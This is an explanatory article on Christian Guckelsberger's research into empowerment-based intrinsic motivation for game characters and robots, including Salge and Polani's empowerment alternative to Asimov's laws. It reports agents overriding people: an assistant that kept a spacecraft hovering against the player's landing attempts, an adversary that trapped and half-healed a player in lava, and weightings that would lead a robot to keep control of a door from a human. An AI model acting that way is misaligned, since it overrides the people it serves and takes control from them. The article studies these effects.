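# Christian Guckelsberger on empowerment, intrinsic motivation and the ethics of autonomous AI

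## Guckelsberger's career and the ideas of intrinsic motivation and empowerment

Christian Guckelsberger (born 1986) is a German computer scientist and art historian at Aalto University in Espoo, Finland. He studies artificial agents, which are programs or robots that sense their surroundings and choose actions, and asks what should motivate them when nobody has given them a task. Most AI systems pursue a goal specified by a designer. Guckelsberger works, mainly in video games, on drives that a machine can compute from its own sensing and acting, and argues that machines need such drives to be creative. His work is relevant to autonomous AI because an agent acting on its own will meet situations for which its designers specified no goal, and will need another way to choose what to do.

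### Career

Guckelsberger studied at the University of Mainz from 2007 to 2014, earning a bachelor's in computer science and a Magister Artium in art history, computer science and business. He wrote his bachelor's thesis with the Adaptive Systems Research Group at the University of Hertfordshire in England, the group that had developed empowerment, the measure central to most of his later work. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), the thesis was about the effect of anticipation on survival and control among several agents with limited resources. His Magister thesis was about algorithms that recommend novel and unexpected works from art collections.

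In 2014 he began a doctorate in London, first at Goldsmiths and from 2018 at Queen Mary. His supervisor was Simon Colton, a pioneer of computational creativity, the field that builds and studies software and robots whose behaviour may count as creative. Christoph Salge, who came from the Hertfordshire group, was one of his advisers and became a regular co-author. In 2018 Guckelsberger spent some months at New York University and at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he worked on collaborative agents in Minecraft.

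He finished his doctorate in 2020 and joined Aalto and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) as a postdoctoral researcher that year. He became an assistant professor in April 2022. Two grants now fund his group until 2029. The Research Council of Finland is paying €1.145 million for a project on "autotelic" creative AI (having one's purpose in oneself), and the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation is paying €540,000 for one on social intrinsic motivation. Guckelsberger's Aalto staff page, which includes an award from September 2026, still lists him as Assistant Professor in Creative Technologies and head of the Autotelic Interaction Research group. Three of the five 2026 publications on the page are about how people use and judge generative AI, so machine motivation is now one of several topics he works on.

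### Intrinsic motivation and the argument from generality

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence", a definition that Salge and Polani (2017) quote in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Extrinsic motivation is doing something for an outcome outside the activity itself, such as playing the piano for a fee rather than for pleasure.

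A program has no obvious satisfactions, so computer scientists substitute a number computed from signals internal to the agent (what it sensed, what it did and how well it predicted the result) and have the agent prefer actions that raise it. The calculation must not depend on what the signals stand for. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton apply this condition strictly in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). They consider game characters that act to relieve hunger only loosely intrinsically motivated, because a programmer has to specify which signal means hunger.

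By that standard, most creative AI is extrinsically motivated. Guckelsberger made this point in a 2023 interview for Aalto University's *Ask a scientist*, explaining that such systems optimise a separate goal, such as making output that people find appealing. He believes that this limits their creative potential and how far they can complement human creativity instead of merely substituting for it.

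Guckelsberger's main argument for intrinsic motivation is that it makes agents more general. A hand-written goal refers to particular things, such as a key to fetch or an exit to reach, and loses its meaning if the game changes and those things are gone. An intrinsic drive refers only to the relation between what the agent does and what it senses afterwards. When the task, the world or the agent's body changes, that relation changes too, so the same drive produces new preferences without anyone rewriting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues give the example of a curious mouse and a curious bird, which would share one drive but behave differently because their bodies and surroundings differ.

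This argument leaves two problems for anyone building a useful machine. First, the agent needs a model of how its actions affect what it senses, and when the world changes, that model must be corrected before the drive can guide the agent sensibly. Second, a drive that can be computed in every world may still produce behaviour that nobody wants in some of them, and only experiments can show whether it does.

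Guckelsberger makes this argument in his 306-page doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020). He used two systematic reviews to build typologies of the benefits and applications of intrinsic rewards and models of intrinsic motivation in computational creativity and game AI. The reviews also showed that earlier work had used only a few kinds of reward and motivation, so he chose empowerment, which few researchers had studied, and built two models on it. One drives game characters that support or challenge a player, and the other estimates a player's experience from the game itself. He tested both with qualitative studies in purpose-built games. He also claims benefits for creative systems in other domains, but supports that claim with theoretical argument rather than studies.

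FCAI's 2021 interview with Guckelsberger, *Teaching creativity to computers*, names household robots and self-driving cars as technologies that could benefit from his research. Those examples are in the interviewer's words, and Guckelsberger reported no experiment with a robot or a car. He is quoted as saying that the work provides a foundation for algorithms that drive "more open-ended and robust human-AI interaction in other domains".

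### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They were looking for one quantity behind several familiar strivings. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and so more places it can get to, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Counting the available actions would be a crude way to measure this, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), therefore borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

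$$E_n(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(S_{t+n}; A_t^n)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's situation at time $t$, and $n$ is the lookahead, the number of future steps over which one computes empowerment. $A_t^n$ stands for the sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ for what the agent senses once the sequence is over. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the sensor reading carries, on average, about which actions the agent took. With the indices left out, its formula is

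$$I(S;A) = \sum_{a,s} p(s|a)\,p(a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s|a)}{\sum_{a'} p(s|a')\,p(a')}$$

where $p(s|a)$ is the probability of sensing $s$ after doing $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent does $a$. The first of these describes the world and the agent's body, the second the agent's habits. An agent that always does the same thing would score zero on mutual information however many options it had. The maximum over all distributions $p(a)$ removes the habits and leaves only what the agent could do.

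In a simple grid world, for example, an agent senses only its own position and can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, with no noise. Each action then has one certain result, so the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct positions the agent can reach. In open space, it can reach five positions in one step. In a straight corridor, it can reach only three, because two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was, as staying put does. If the agent is dead, its actions don't affect what it senses, so there is only one outcome.

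| Situation | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Corridor | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Dead | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Two steps in the open allow 25 action sequences, but these lead to only 13 different cells because many sequences end in the same one (moving left then right has the same result as idling twice). The number of sequences grows quickly with the lookahead, reaching almost ten million at ten steps, so calculating empowerment by brute force soon takes a lot of computing time.

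An agent that maximises empowerment compares the situations its next action could lead to and picks the action with the highest expected empowerment. At the end of a corridor, it steps out into the room, where it has more options. It need not use them, since empowerment measures only potential influence. The agent also avoids death without being told to survive, because a dead agent has zero empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), summarise the principle as "keep your options open". On an endless empty grid, the principle gives no guidance because every cell has the same value.

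Klyubin and colleagues' experiment with a box shows on a small scale the generality that Guckelsberger values. With a lookahead of five steps, an agent on an empty grid has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. A fixed box blocks some paths, and the value near it falls as low as 5.86. If the agent can push the box, the value near it rises to as much as 7.79, because the agent now controls where the box ends up as well as where it stands. The formula is the same in all three cases. But the increase depends on the agent sensing the box. When they removed the box's position from the sensor, the value went back to 5.93 everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. Someone has to decide what the agent senses and how far ahead it looks, and those decisions shape its behaviour even though no goal appears in the formula.

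Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the effect of an action on the agent's sensor readings less predictable. An agent with two actions that lead to two different cells has 1 bit of empowerment. If it ends up in the wrong cell one time in ten, the value drops to 0.53 bits. If this happens half the time, the value is zero, although the agent still has two actions and can still reach both cells. Other agents can cause such noise. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an agent lost empowerment when it interacted with another whose behaviour it could not predict accurately, and it avoided collisions purely by maximising its own empowerment. Researchers are still extending the measure to groups. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) computed it for two agents joined by a tendon and for a simulated flock, and observed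 characteristic forms of group organisation in each.

### One name for many quantities

Empowerment is only one of the quantities called intrinsic motivation. A review from January 2026, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, covers it alongside the free energy principle and the maximisation of information gain, among others, and Salge and Polani list artificial curiosity and learning progress. These drives can lead to opposite behaviour. One that simply rewards surprise would send an agent towards the unpredictable neighbour that empowerment makes it avoid. So a result about empowerment may not hold for intrinsic motivation in general, and the argument from generality gives no reason to prefer one of these drives, since it applies to all of them.

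Psychology has a similar problem. Self-determination theory, founded by Ryan and Deci, holds that intrinsic motivation rests partly on a "need for competence", which its texts treat as a single thing. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025), which Guckelsberger co-wrote, matches four separate facets of this need to existing models from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

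| Facet | What the person observes | Matching models | What guides the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectance | My action had an effect, intended or not | RIDE | Changes it causes in what it senses |
| Skill use | I have a chance to use a skill, or am using one | Learning progress, VIC, DIAYN | Changes in its performance; skills it can tell apart by their results |
| Task performance | I am doing well at something I meant to do | RIG, CURIOUS | Closeness to a goal it set itself; goals at which its success rate is changing |
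| Capacity growth | My skills are getting stronger or more numerous | IMRL, VIC | Notable events it did not expect to reach; a wide range of distinct skills |

RIDE shows how much a formula forces into the open. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

where $\phi$ is a learned description of the situation that keeps the features the agent can influence, and $N$ counts how often the agent has been in the new situation. The numerator rewards having an effect. The denominator makes the same effect worth less each time, which brings in novelty. Robert White, the psychologist from whom the theory took the idea of effectance, did require novelty, while recent texts in self-determination theory do not. Anyone who writes the reward down has to choose. The formulas also bring out preconditions that the theory leaves unstated, for example that an agent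 must be able to tell its own effects from changes with other causes.

Some of the facets overlap. Learning progress, the rate at which performance changes, can represent finding a chance to use a skill, doing well at a task that demands skill, and getting better at a skill. Lintunen and colleagues take this overlap as support for the theory's treatment of the facets as one need. They could not say how effectance, adding new skills and simply doing well at an intended task relate to one another or to the other facets. They cover empowerment through VIC and DIAYN, which they match mainly to skill use, whereas Salge and Polani connect empowerment with effectance, competence and self-determination. Lintunen and colleagues acknowledge that some matches are loose. For example, an IMRL agent adds a skill the first time a notable event occurs, but gets no reward for adding it. The matching is conceptual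 and uses hand-picked examples. Other researchers have studied learning progress in both people and machines, but Lintunen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they call for more empirical work on how well such models explain human data.

The same four researchers later used a toy model to show that the choice of facet matters (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026). They count "at least three" facets of competence, no longer listing skill use separately, and write two of them as equations. Let $s(t)$ be a person's degree of success on attempt $t$, from 0 to 1. If competence is task performance, satisfaction equals $s(t)$. If it is capacity growth, satisfaction equals $s(t) - s(t-1)$, the improvement since the last attempt. Someone who scores 0.9 twice in a row gets 0.9 under the first equation and 0 under the second, while someone who goes from 0.1 to 0.3 gets 0.3 and 0.2. Each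 equation fits some of the evidence. In questionnaires, people report feeling more competent as tasks get easier, yet players of very hard video games keep going through repeated failure and describe what they learn as motivating. Deterding and colleagues suspect that the common questionnaires mostly measure performance. A machine built on the first equation would stay with whatever it found easiest, while one built on the second would drop a task once it had mastered it and look for the hardest one it could still learn.

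## Game characters that help or hinder, and predicting how players feel

Many games need characters that help others, but an agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no reason to do so. Programmers usually script non-player characters, which the computer controls, but a script, like any hand-written goal, can fail when the game changes. Guckelsberger instead proposes coupled empowerment, in which the character chooses its actions by their effect on both the player's empowerment and its own.

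### The coupled empowerment rule

Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote the rule for a companion in their 2016 paper. Without the time indices it is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\left(\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[E^P]_a + \alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[E^C]_a + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[E^T]_a\right)$$

where $s$ is the current situation and $a$ is an action open to the companion. $E^P$ is the player's empowerment and $E^C$ the companion's own. $E^T$ is transfer empowerment, which is how much the companion's possible actions could change what the player will later sense. The companion can't know what the player will do, so $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]_a$ averages each quantity over everything that might follow the action. The three $\alpha$ values are weights, and $\arg\max$ selects the action with the highest total.

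To score an action, the companion simulates the action and the enemies' responses, then computes what the player's empowerment would be at the player's next turn. It then simulates each move the player might make and computes what the other two quantities would be at its own next turn.

The paper's weights are 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for transfer. Suppose that an enemy is about to kill the player and the companion can either shoot the enemy or run away. The bits in this table are invented for illustration:

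| Action | Player (× 0.5) | Companion (× 0.2) | Transfer (× 0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Flee while the player dies | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Fleeing would leave the companion with one more bit of empowerment than shooting. But the player would die, and a dead player has no empowerment and the companion can't affect what they sense, so shooting scores much higher overall.

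The transfer term matters most when the player walks away. Once the player is in another room, nothing the companion does within its lookahead affects the player's empowerment, so that empowerment can't guide the companion's choice of action. The companion's own empowerment is lower in a narrow corridor than in a room, so without the transfer term it would stay in the middle of its room. Because transfer empowerment is high only where the companion can affect the player, it draws the companion into what Guckelsberger and colleagues call operational proximity, a position from which it could help. In their test, the companion followed the player through the corridor only if the transfer weight was at least 0.3, which is their default.

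### The companion

The test game was a small dungeon crawler in which the player must get through rooms and corridors, defeat enemies and reach a goal. Characters take turns to move one step, shoot or idle. Each character senses its own position, direction and health, and the position of anyone within two cells. Enemies always chase or shoot the nearest character that is not an enemy. The companion's lookahead was two.

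Guckelsberger and colleagues set out three duties for a good companion. It should keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and keep itself able to help. They built scenarios to test each duty and watched how the character behaved under the rule, without programming the duties into it.

In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player and the companion faces the enemy. As long as the player's weight was above zero, the companion killed the enemy whatever the other two weights were. But it protected the player only if its lookahead was larger than the player's health. With a lookahead of two, it would have ignored an attack on a player with two health points. In many games a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so its empowerment doesn't fall until it dies, and a lookahead of two would have been too short to include the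 player's death.

Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making each action work with a probability equal to the character's remaining health divided by its maximum health. Otherwise, the action has the same result as idling. An imaginary character that can only stay put or step forward would have 1 bit of empowerment at full health, 0.32 bits at half health and 0.14 bits at a quarter. With this change, each wound affected the calculation immediately, and the companion protected the player from injury as well as death. They regard the fix as a shortcut that a longer lookahead would make unnecessary.

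Another scenario tested whether the companion would block the player's way. Standing directly beside the player lowers the player's empowerment, while moving far away lowers transfer empowerment. The companion stayed on the cells diagonal to the player, from which it led or followed. It sometimes fled from the player because, when working out its own prospects, it treated every player action as equally likely, including the player shooting it.

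Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" assumption. When the companion predicts what the player will do, it ignores any action that would probably reduce its own empowerment from above zero to zero in one step. They consider some such assumption strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. The assumption is small, but it is a concession, because it does not follow from empowerment and the rule was supposed to work without anyone telling the character what to expect from the player.

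In the last scenario, separate enemies threaten the companion and the player at the same time. If the player would be hurt but not killed, the companion first escapes its own attacker and lets the player get hurt. It then kills the player's attacker before the player dies, and eventually kills its own attacker. If the player has one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player.

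The same weights produce both outcomes, as the invented numbers from the table show. A sacrifice that leaves the player with 3 bits and the companion with none scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Escaping while the player dies scores 0.6, so the sacrifice is better. If the player would survive the attack with 2 bits, escaping scores at least 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, so the companion saves itself first. Nobody programmed this switch, but it depends on the weights.

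### The adversary

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) created an enemy in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The default weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, with a lookahead of three. They extended the dungeon with lava, tiles that restore health, and turrets that fire when a character steps on a trigger tile elsewhere. They then changed the level and the characters' abilities to see how the adversary would adapt.

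With a ranged attack and the default weights, the adversary stayed in its own half of the arena and shot the player only if the player entered it. They call this character an opportunist. When they set the player's weight to −1 and reduced the adversary's own weight to almost zero, the adversary hunted the player down. They call this version a daredevil.

The lava experiment took place on a platform surrounded by lava, which removes one of a character's four health points per turn. An adversary that could only move walked up to the player and blocked the way. When it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and cut off every route back.

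Guckelsberger and colleagues then gave the adversary the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was nearly dead, it healed them just enough to keep them alive, leaving them too weak to get back to the platform. A living player adds to the adversary's own empowerment because the adversary can act on them, and a trapped player with little health has very little empowerment. When the researchers lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

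CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, an EU summary of the project behind this work, says the antagonist kills the player if it can and otherwise pushes or blocks them. The healing scenario, the most striking result in the two studies, doesn't fit that description and is more unsettling. The summary adds that antagonistic behaviour would be dangerous in real robots.

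In the turret experiment, the player walks down a corridor lined with three turrets while the adversary stands in a separate area next to the triggers. The adversary's own empowerment doesn't indicate which trigger to use, but transfer empowerment peaks around the trigger whose turret could hit the player at that moment. The adversary fired the right turrets as the player advanced and waited between triggers when the player was between turrets. As the player neared the opening between the two areas, the adversary left the triggers and attacked directly. When it had only one of its two health points left, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance. The adversary could therefore distinguish operational proximity from physical closeness by itself.

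Hindering someone can also help them. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues proposed that creative agents use the rule to lift or impose constraints on a partner. For example, a drawing program might limit a painter to thick brushes so that the painter masters them. They worked through thought examples but ran no experiment.

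### Limits, a quantitative test and larger worlds

In both studies, the researchers designed the scenarios and judged the behaviour themselves. Guckelsberger and colleagues defended this in 2018 by arguing that numbers would not capture novelty and believability in enough detail, and presented the work as preparation for a quantitative study. This is reasonable for a first look at a new rule, but the results come from situations chosen to bring out the behaviour the rule can produce. They give little evidence of how often it would produce that behaviour elsewhere.

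They also set the weights by hand. In the 2016 paper, they accepted that their values might not work in another game and suggested two alternatives. The companion could rank its aims strictly, with the player's empowerment first, or a program could evolve the weights over many automated games. By 2018, they were presenting the adjustable weights as an advantage, since different settings give a designer different characters. This is a good answer for enemies, where variety is welcome, but a weaker one for a companion, which has to be reliably helpful.

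Both characters also modelled the player as acting at random. The adversary treated a player on the platform as being as likely to walk into the lava as to stay put. Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed modelling the player as an empowerment maximiser instead, and eventually inferring the player's actual goals. They advised against assuming that the player wants to minimise the adversary's empowerment, because people often avoid enemies unless fighting helps them win.

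The rule does not represent the player's goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues observe that progress in most games brings more options, such as better weapons or more units, so they use an increase in empowerment as a proxy for progress. A game could easily lack this link, and *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that a win condition can conflict with empowerment.

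*A quantitative study of interactions*, a later Aalto master's thesis that Guckelsberger advised, reports 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying rules, in which a search algorithm played alongside characters with different weights. The hostile setting lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge.

So the quantitative evidence supports the adversary but not the companion, plausibly because hindering requires less knowledge than helping. Taking away options tends to hurt players whatever they are trying to do, while extra options help only if players need them. The thesis covers one test game and no human players, so it doesn't rule out a helpful companion. But anyone who cites the 2016 study as evidence that the rule produces help should cite this result too.

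The remaining objection is that the computation grows exponentially with the lookahead. For a single agent with 12 actions in a Minecraft-like world, Salge and colleagues found that checking every four-action sequence took 22,621 simulated actions. There are about 62 billion ten-action sequences. They used a tree search that concentrates on sequences whose opening actions have led to new outcomes so far. In one test, the agent stood on a small platform in lava and had to notice a narrow bridge to a much larger area. With at most 10,000 simulated actions, the agent headed for the bridge in 52% of runs using the best version of the search, compared with 2% using random sampling. The method works only where the result of each action is certain, and it computes only the agent's own empowerment.

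Later work has taken learned estimates of empowerment much further. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one part of an agent to learn many skills with distinguishable results. The better those results identify the skill that produced them, the higher the estimated empowerment of the starting situation. A second part learns to reach situations with high estimates. In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, these agents made tools and built houses at night when enemies appeared. Ji and colleagues had to restrict the measure to the agent's inventory, because otherwise the agent would have gained from being able to lower its own health as well as raise it.

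That work concerns one agent. With many agents, computing transfer empowerment for every pair takes a lot of processing (ten agents make 90 ordered pairs). *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) therefore substitutes joint empowerment, the influence of all agents' actions together on the next state. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) uses neural networks to estimate how much the other agents' actions could influence what each agent does, and trains the agents with that estimate. Shah and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as interference with each agent's control over its own future. These methods reduce the computation needed for parts of the coupled rule, but designers would still need evidence that a fast companion helps.

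### Predicting player experience

Guckelsberger's other use of empowerment in games leaves the characters alone and measures the level. A program that generates thousands of levels can't ask people how each one feels. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Player Experience without the Player*, proposed that an AI player go through the level instead. Their program records the situations the AI player passes through, computes an empowerment value for each and averages them into one number for the level. The value for a situation $s$ is

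$$\mathbb{E}[E^n]_s = \sum_{a} p(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, E^n_{s'}$$

which is the empowerment of the situations $s'$ that could come next, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each action $a$ and how likely that action is to lead there. Nobody has to tell the program what a gap or a monster means. The prediction does depend on the AI player passing through roughly the situations that a person would.

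They tested the idea with RoboRunner, a game in which a robot rolls to the right by itself and the player presses one button to make it jump over gaps. Using a lookahead of one, they generated levels with average values of 0.65 (low), 0.75 (a tutorial) and 0.85 (high). Levels below 0.65 were almost unplayable, and those above 0.95 had hardly any gaps.

Eight people took part, most of them from the university's postgraduate games programmes. Each played the tutorial and then a low and a high level in balanced order, until they finished or had made five attempts. They said what they were thinking as they played. Guckelsberger and colleagues then asked whether the levels differed, whether they felt different and which was more enjoyable. They transcribed the recordings and grouped the remarks into themes.

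The levels differed most clearly in challenge. Players consistently found the low level harder, in the speed it demanded and in judging distances, and more than half had to concentrate harder on it. Almost all felt more passive on the high level, where they spent long stretches waiting, although one player filled the time by jumping for fun. Most preferred the low level. Players also mentioned learning and emotion, as they remembered where they had died and got upset at dying there again, but the analysis did not establish how these themes were linked to the others.

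The preference for low empowerment suggests that a designer can't simply maximise empowerment and expect people to enjoy the game more. Guckelsberger and colleagues think empowerment affects challenge, involvement, attention, learning and emotion indirectly. They think it may relate more directly to effectance (the sense that one's actions have an effect), uncertainty about the outcome and perceived control. Those three did not emerge as separate themes, so the proposed direct links rest mainly on theory and a few remarks.

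The study shows that levels with different empowerment can feel different, but it did not compare numerical predictions with players' ratings. In RoboRunner, levels with low empowerment also had shorter platforms and more gaps, so counting the gaps might have predicted players' experience just as well. The argument for using empowerment is that it should also apply to games without gaps, and Guckelsberger and colleagues considered this the most important thing to test next.

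In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) used AI players' results to predict how often people passed each of 168 levels of *Angry Birds Dream Blast* and how many then quit for at least a week. They based the predictions on measures of the AI players' success, such as moves left over, rather than on empowerment, and used data from 95,266 human players. Their best method had a typical error of about 12 percentage points on pass rates, down from about 14 for earlier methods, but it hardly improved the predictions of quitting.

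## Empowerment as a replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics

In a 2017 paper, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed giving robots empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Guckelsberger's name often comes up in connection with the proposal, but Salge and Polani wrote the paper alone. According to its contribution statement, they developed the idea together, and Salge wrote and ran the simulations. They trace the core of the idea to a 2014 workshop paper they wrote with Cornelius Glackin, two years before Guckelsberger's companion appeared. They thank Guckelsberger and Glackin for discussions and cite the companion as evidence that empowerment can produce protective behaviour.

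### Three laws and three quantities

Asimov set out the laws in a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

Salge and Polani share the aims behind the laws, which they summarise as safety, compliance and robustness, but object to expressing those aims in words. A robot senses the world so differently from a person that it can't easily connect a word such as "harm" with its own sensor readings. Even perfect command of language would not solve the problem, since lawyers still argue about what counts as harm, and several of Asimov's stories are about robots that find loopholes. The second law requires even more of the robot, which would have to understand any order anyone might give.

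They propose that the robot compute three quantities instead and choose actions that raise them.

| Aim of the law | Quantity | Whose actions could change whose sensor readings | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect humans | Human empowerment | The human's actions, the human's readings | Removes threats and obstacles, keeps out of the way |
| Obey humans | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's actions, the robot's readings | Stays where the human can affect it, reacts predictably |
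| Protect itself | Robot empowerment | The robot's actions, the robot's readings | Avoids damage and getting stuck |

In Salge and Polani's simulation of protection, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The beam doesn't harm the robot, and the robot's body can interrupt it. They calculated the person's empowerment for each position the robot might take. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then get past. It was low when the robot was right beside the person and in the way, and it did not vary with the robot's position when the robot was too far away to affect the person. The peak was pronounced only when the person was close to the beam. A robot acting to increase the person's empowerment would therefore block the laser when someone was close enough to cross, without any rule about lasers. This is one hand-built scene, and Salge and Polani call their simulations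 proofs of principle.

To study compliance, they simulated a robot that shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring at that distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it. In another version, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, and transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view. People could learn how a robot reacts in this way and use their movements as simple gestures.

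Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from obeying spoken orders. The quantity is higher when the robot reacts more consistently, whatever the reaction is. A robot that always moved in the opposite direction to the person would score as well as one that copied them, so any preference for useful reactions has to come from the person's own empowerment.

### Which way transfer should run

Guckelsberger's companion uses transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from companion to player. Either direction can make an agent follow a person, but Salge and Polani give two reasons for preferring transfer from human to robot.

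One agent's influence on another depends partly on how the other responds. In human-to-robot transfer, the robot is the one responding, and it can make its responses more reliable. Robot-to-human transfer depends partly on the person's responses, which people should not have to adapt to suit a robot.

The other problem concerns control. If one agent fully controls something that both can sense, the second agent has no control over it. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment began to fall exactly where human-to-robot transfer rose. Rewarding the robot for its influence on the human could therefore reward it for taking control away from the human.

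An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a door is the only thing that can change, both agents can sense it, and whoever holds the key decides whether it is open. The key holder has 1 bit of influence over what each agent senses, and the other agent has none. The table uses the companion's default weights of 0.5 for the human, 0.2 for the robot and 0.3 for transfer.

| Direction of transfer | Human holds the key | Robot holds the key |
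|---|---|---|
| Robot to human | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Human to robot | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

With the companion's version, the robot has no reason to hand over the key, and with a slightly higher transfer weight it would keep the key. With Salge and Polani's version, the robot clearly prefers to give it away.

The companion's version has an advantage in a game because it draws the companion to places where it can help. Human-to-robot transfer draws a robot to places where the person can affect it, and it may not be able to help from there. But for a robot that shares a home or workplace with people, keeping the person in control seems better.

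### Limits and a conjecture

Salge and Polani say explicitly that the three quantities are not a complete account of ethical robot behaviour. They also describe several practical limits.

The most serious problem is the short lookahead. A robot might stop a bullet or a fall, but it would miss harm that builds up slowly. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental law, which restricts what people may do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short lookahead would register only the restriction. The game companion at first ignored non-fatal injuries because of its short lookahead. Salge says in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* that it sometimes even shot the player.

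The robot also needs a model of the human. It must recognise people and know what they can do and sense. If it has to learn this, it will predict people poorly at first and may avoid them, because unpredictability lowers empowerment. Salge and Polani suggest that such a robot would need something like the socialisation of animals and children.

Another difficulty is choosing the human's sensors. The simulated people sensed only their own position, so the robot had reason to protect only their freedom of movement. A designer who wants the robot to protect a person's ability to see or to talk to others has to include the corresponding sensors. Some of the ambiguity of "harm" therefore remains in the choice of sensors.

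It is also unclear how to weight the three quantities. If human empowerment always took priority, the other two would rarely affect the robot's choice, because almost any action changes human empowerment a little. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Asimov's first law forbids the scratch, yet many people would accept it. A weighted sum can allow the scratch, but the weights are arbitrary.

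Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that maximised only human empowerment, looking far enough ahead, might also protect itself and respond to people without separate terms for either. People build robots to extend their own options, and a destroyed or unresponsive robot can't do that. The robot would accept the scratch because the surviving robots could prevent many worse injuries. The other two quantities would then be shortcuts for robots that can't look far ahead. They did not test the conjecture, and it depends on the hardest calculation, which is computing empowerment far into the future. Salge told Quanta Magazine that this difficulty was the main reason they had not yet put the framework on a real robot.

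### Options and wishes

People often give up options on purpose, for example by taking a job or boarding a plane. A robot that protects their options could get in their way. Later experiments on assistants show both benefits and drawbacks of ignoring a person's goals.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which Polani co-wrote, compared an assistant that raises human empowerment with one that infers the human's goal. In one test, a simulated human was in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that the assistant could move. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals.

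| Assistant | Human reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had moved a block onto the true goal. The human then waited beside it and gave no further clue, so the assistant never corrected its mistake. Raising the human's empowerment avoided this failure, but the human took longer to reach the goal than with an assistant that knew the two likely goals.

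Du and colleagues also tested real users on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Instead of empowerment itself, they used a measure that is quicker to compute, the variety of situations the craft could end up in, and combined it with the game's reward for landing. This raised the users' success rate. But when they gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the player's attempts to land and kept the craft hovering, because the player has more options in the air than on the ground.

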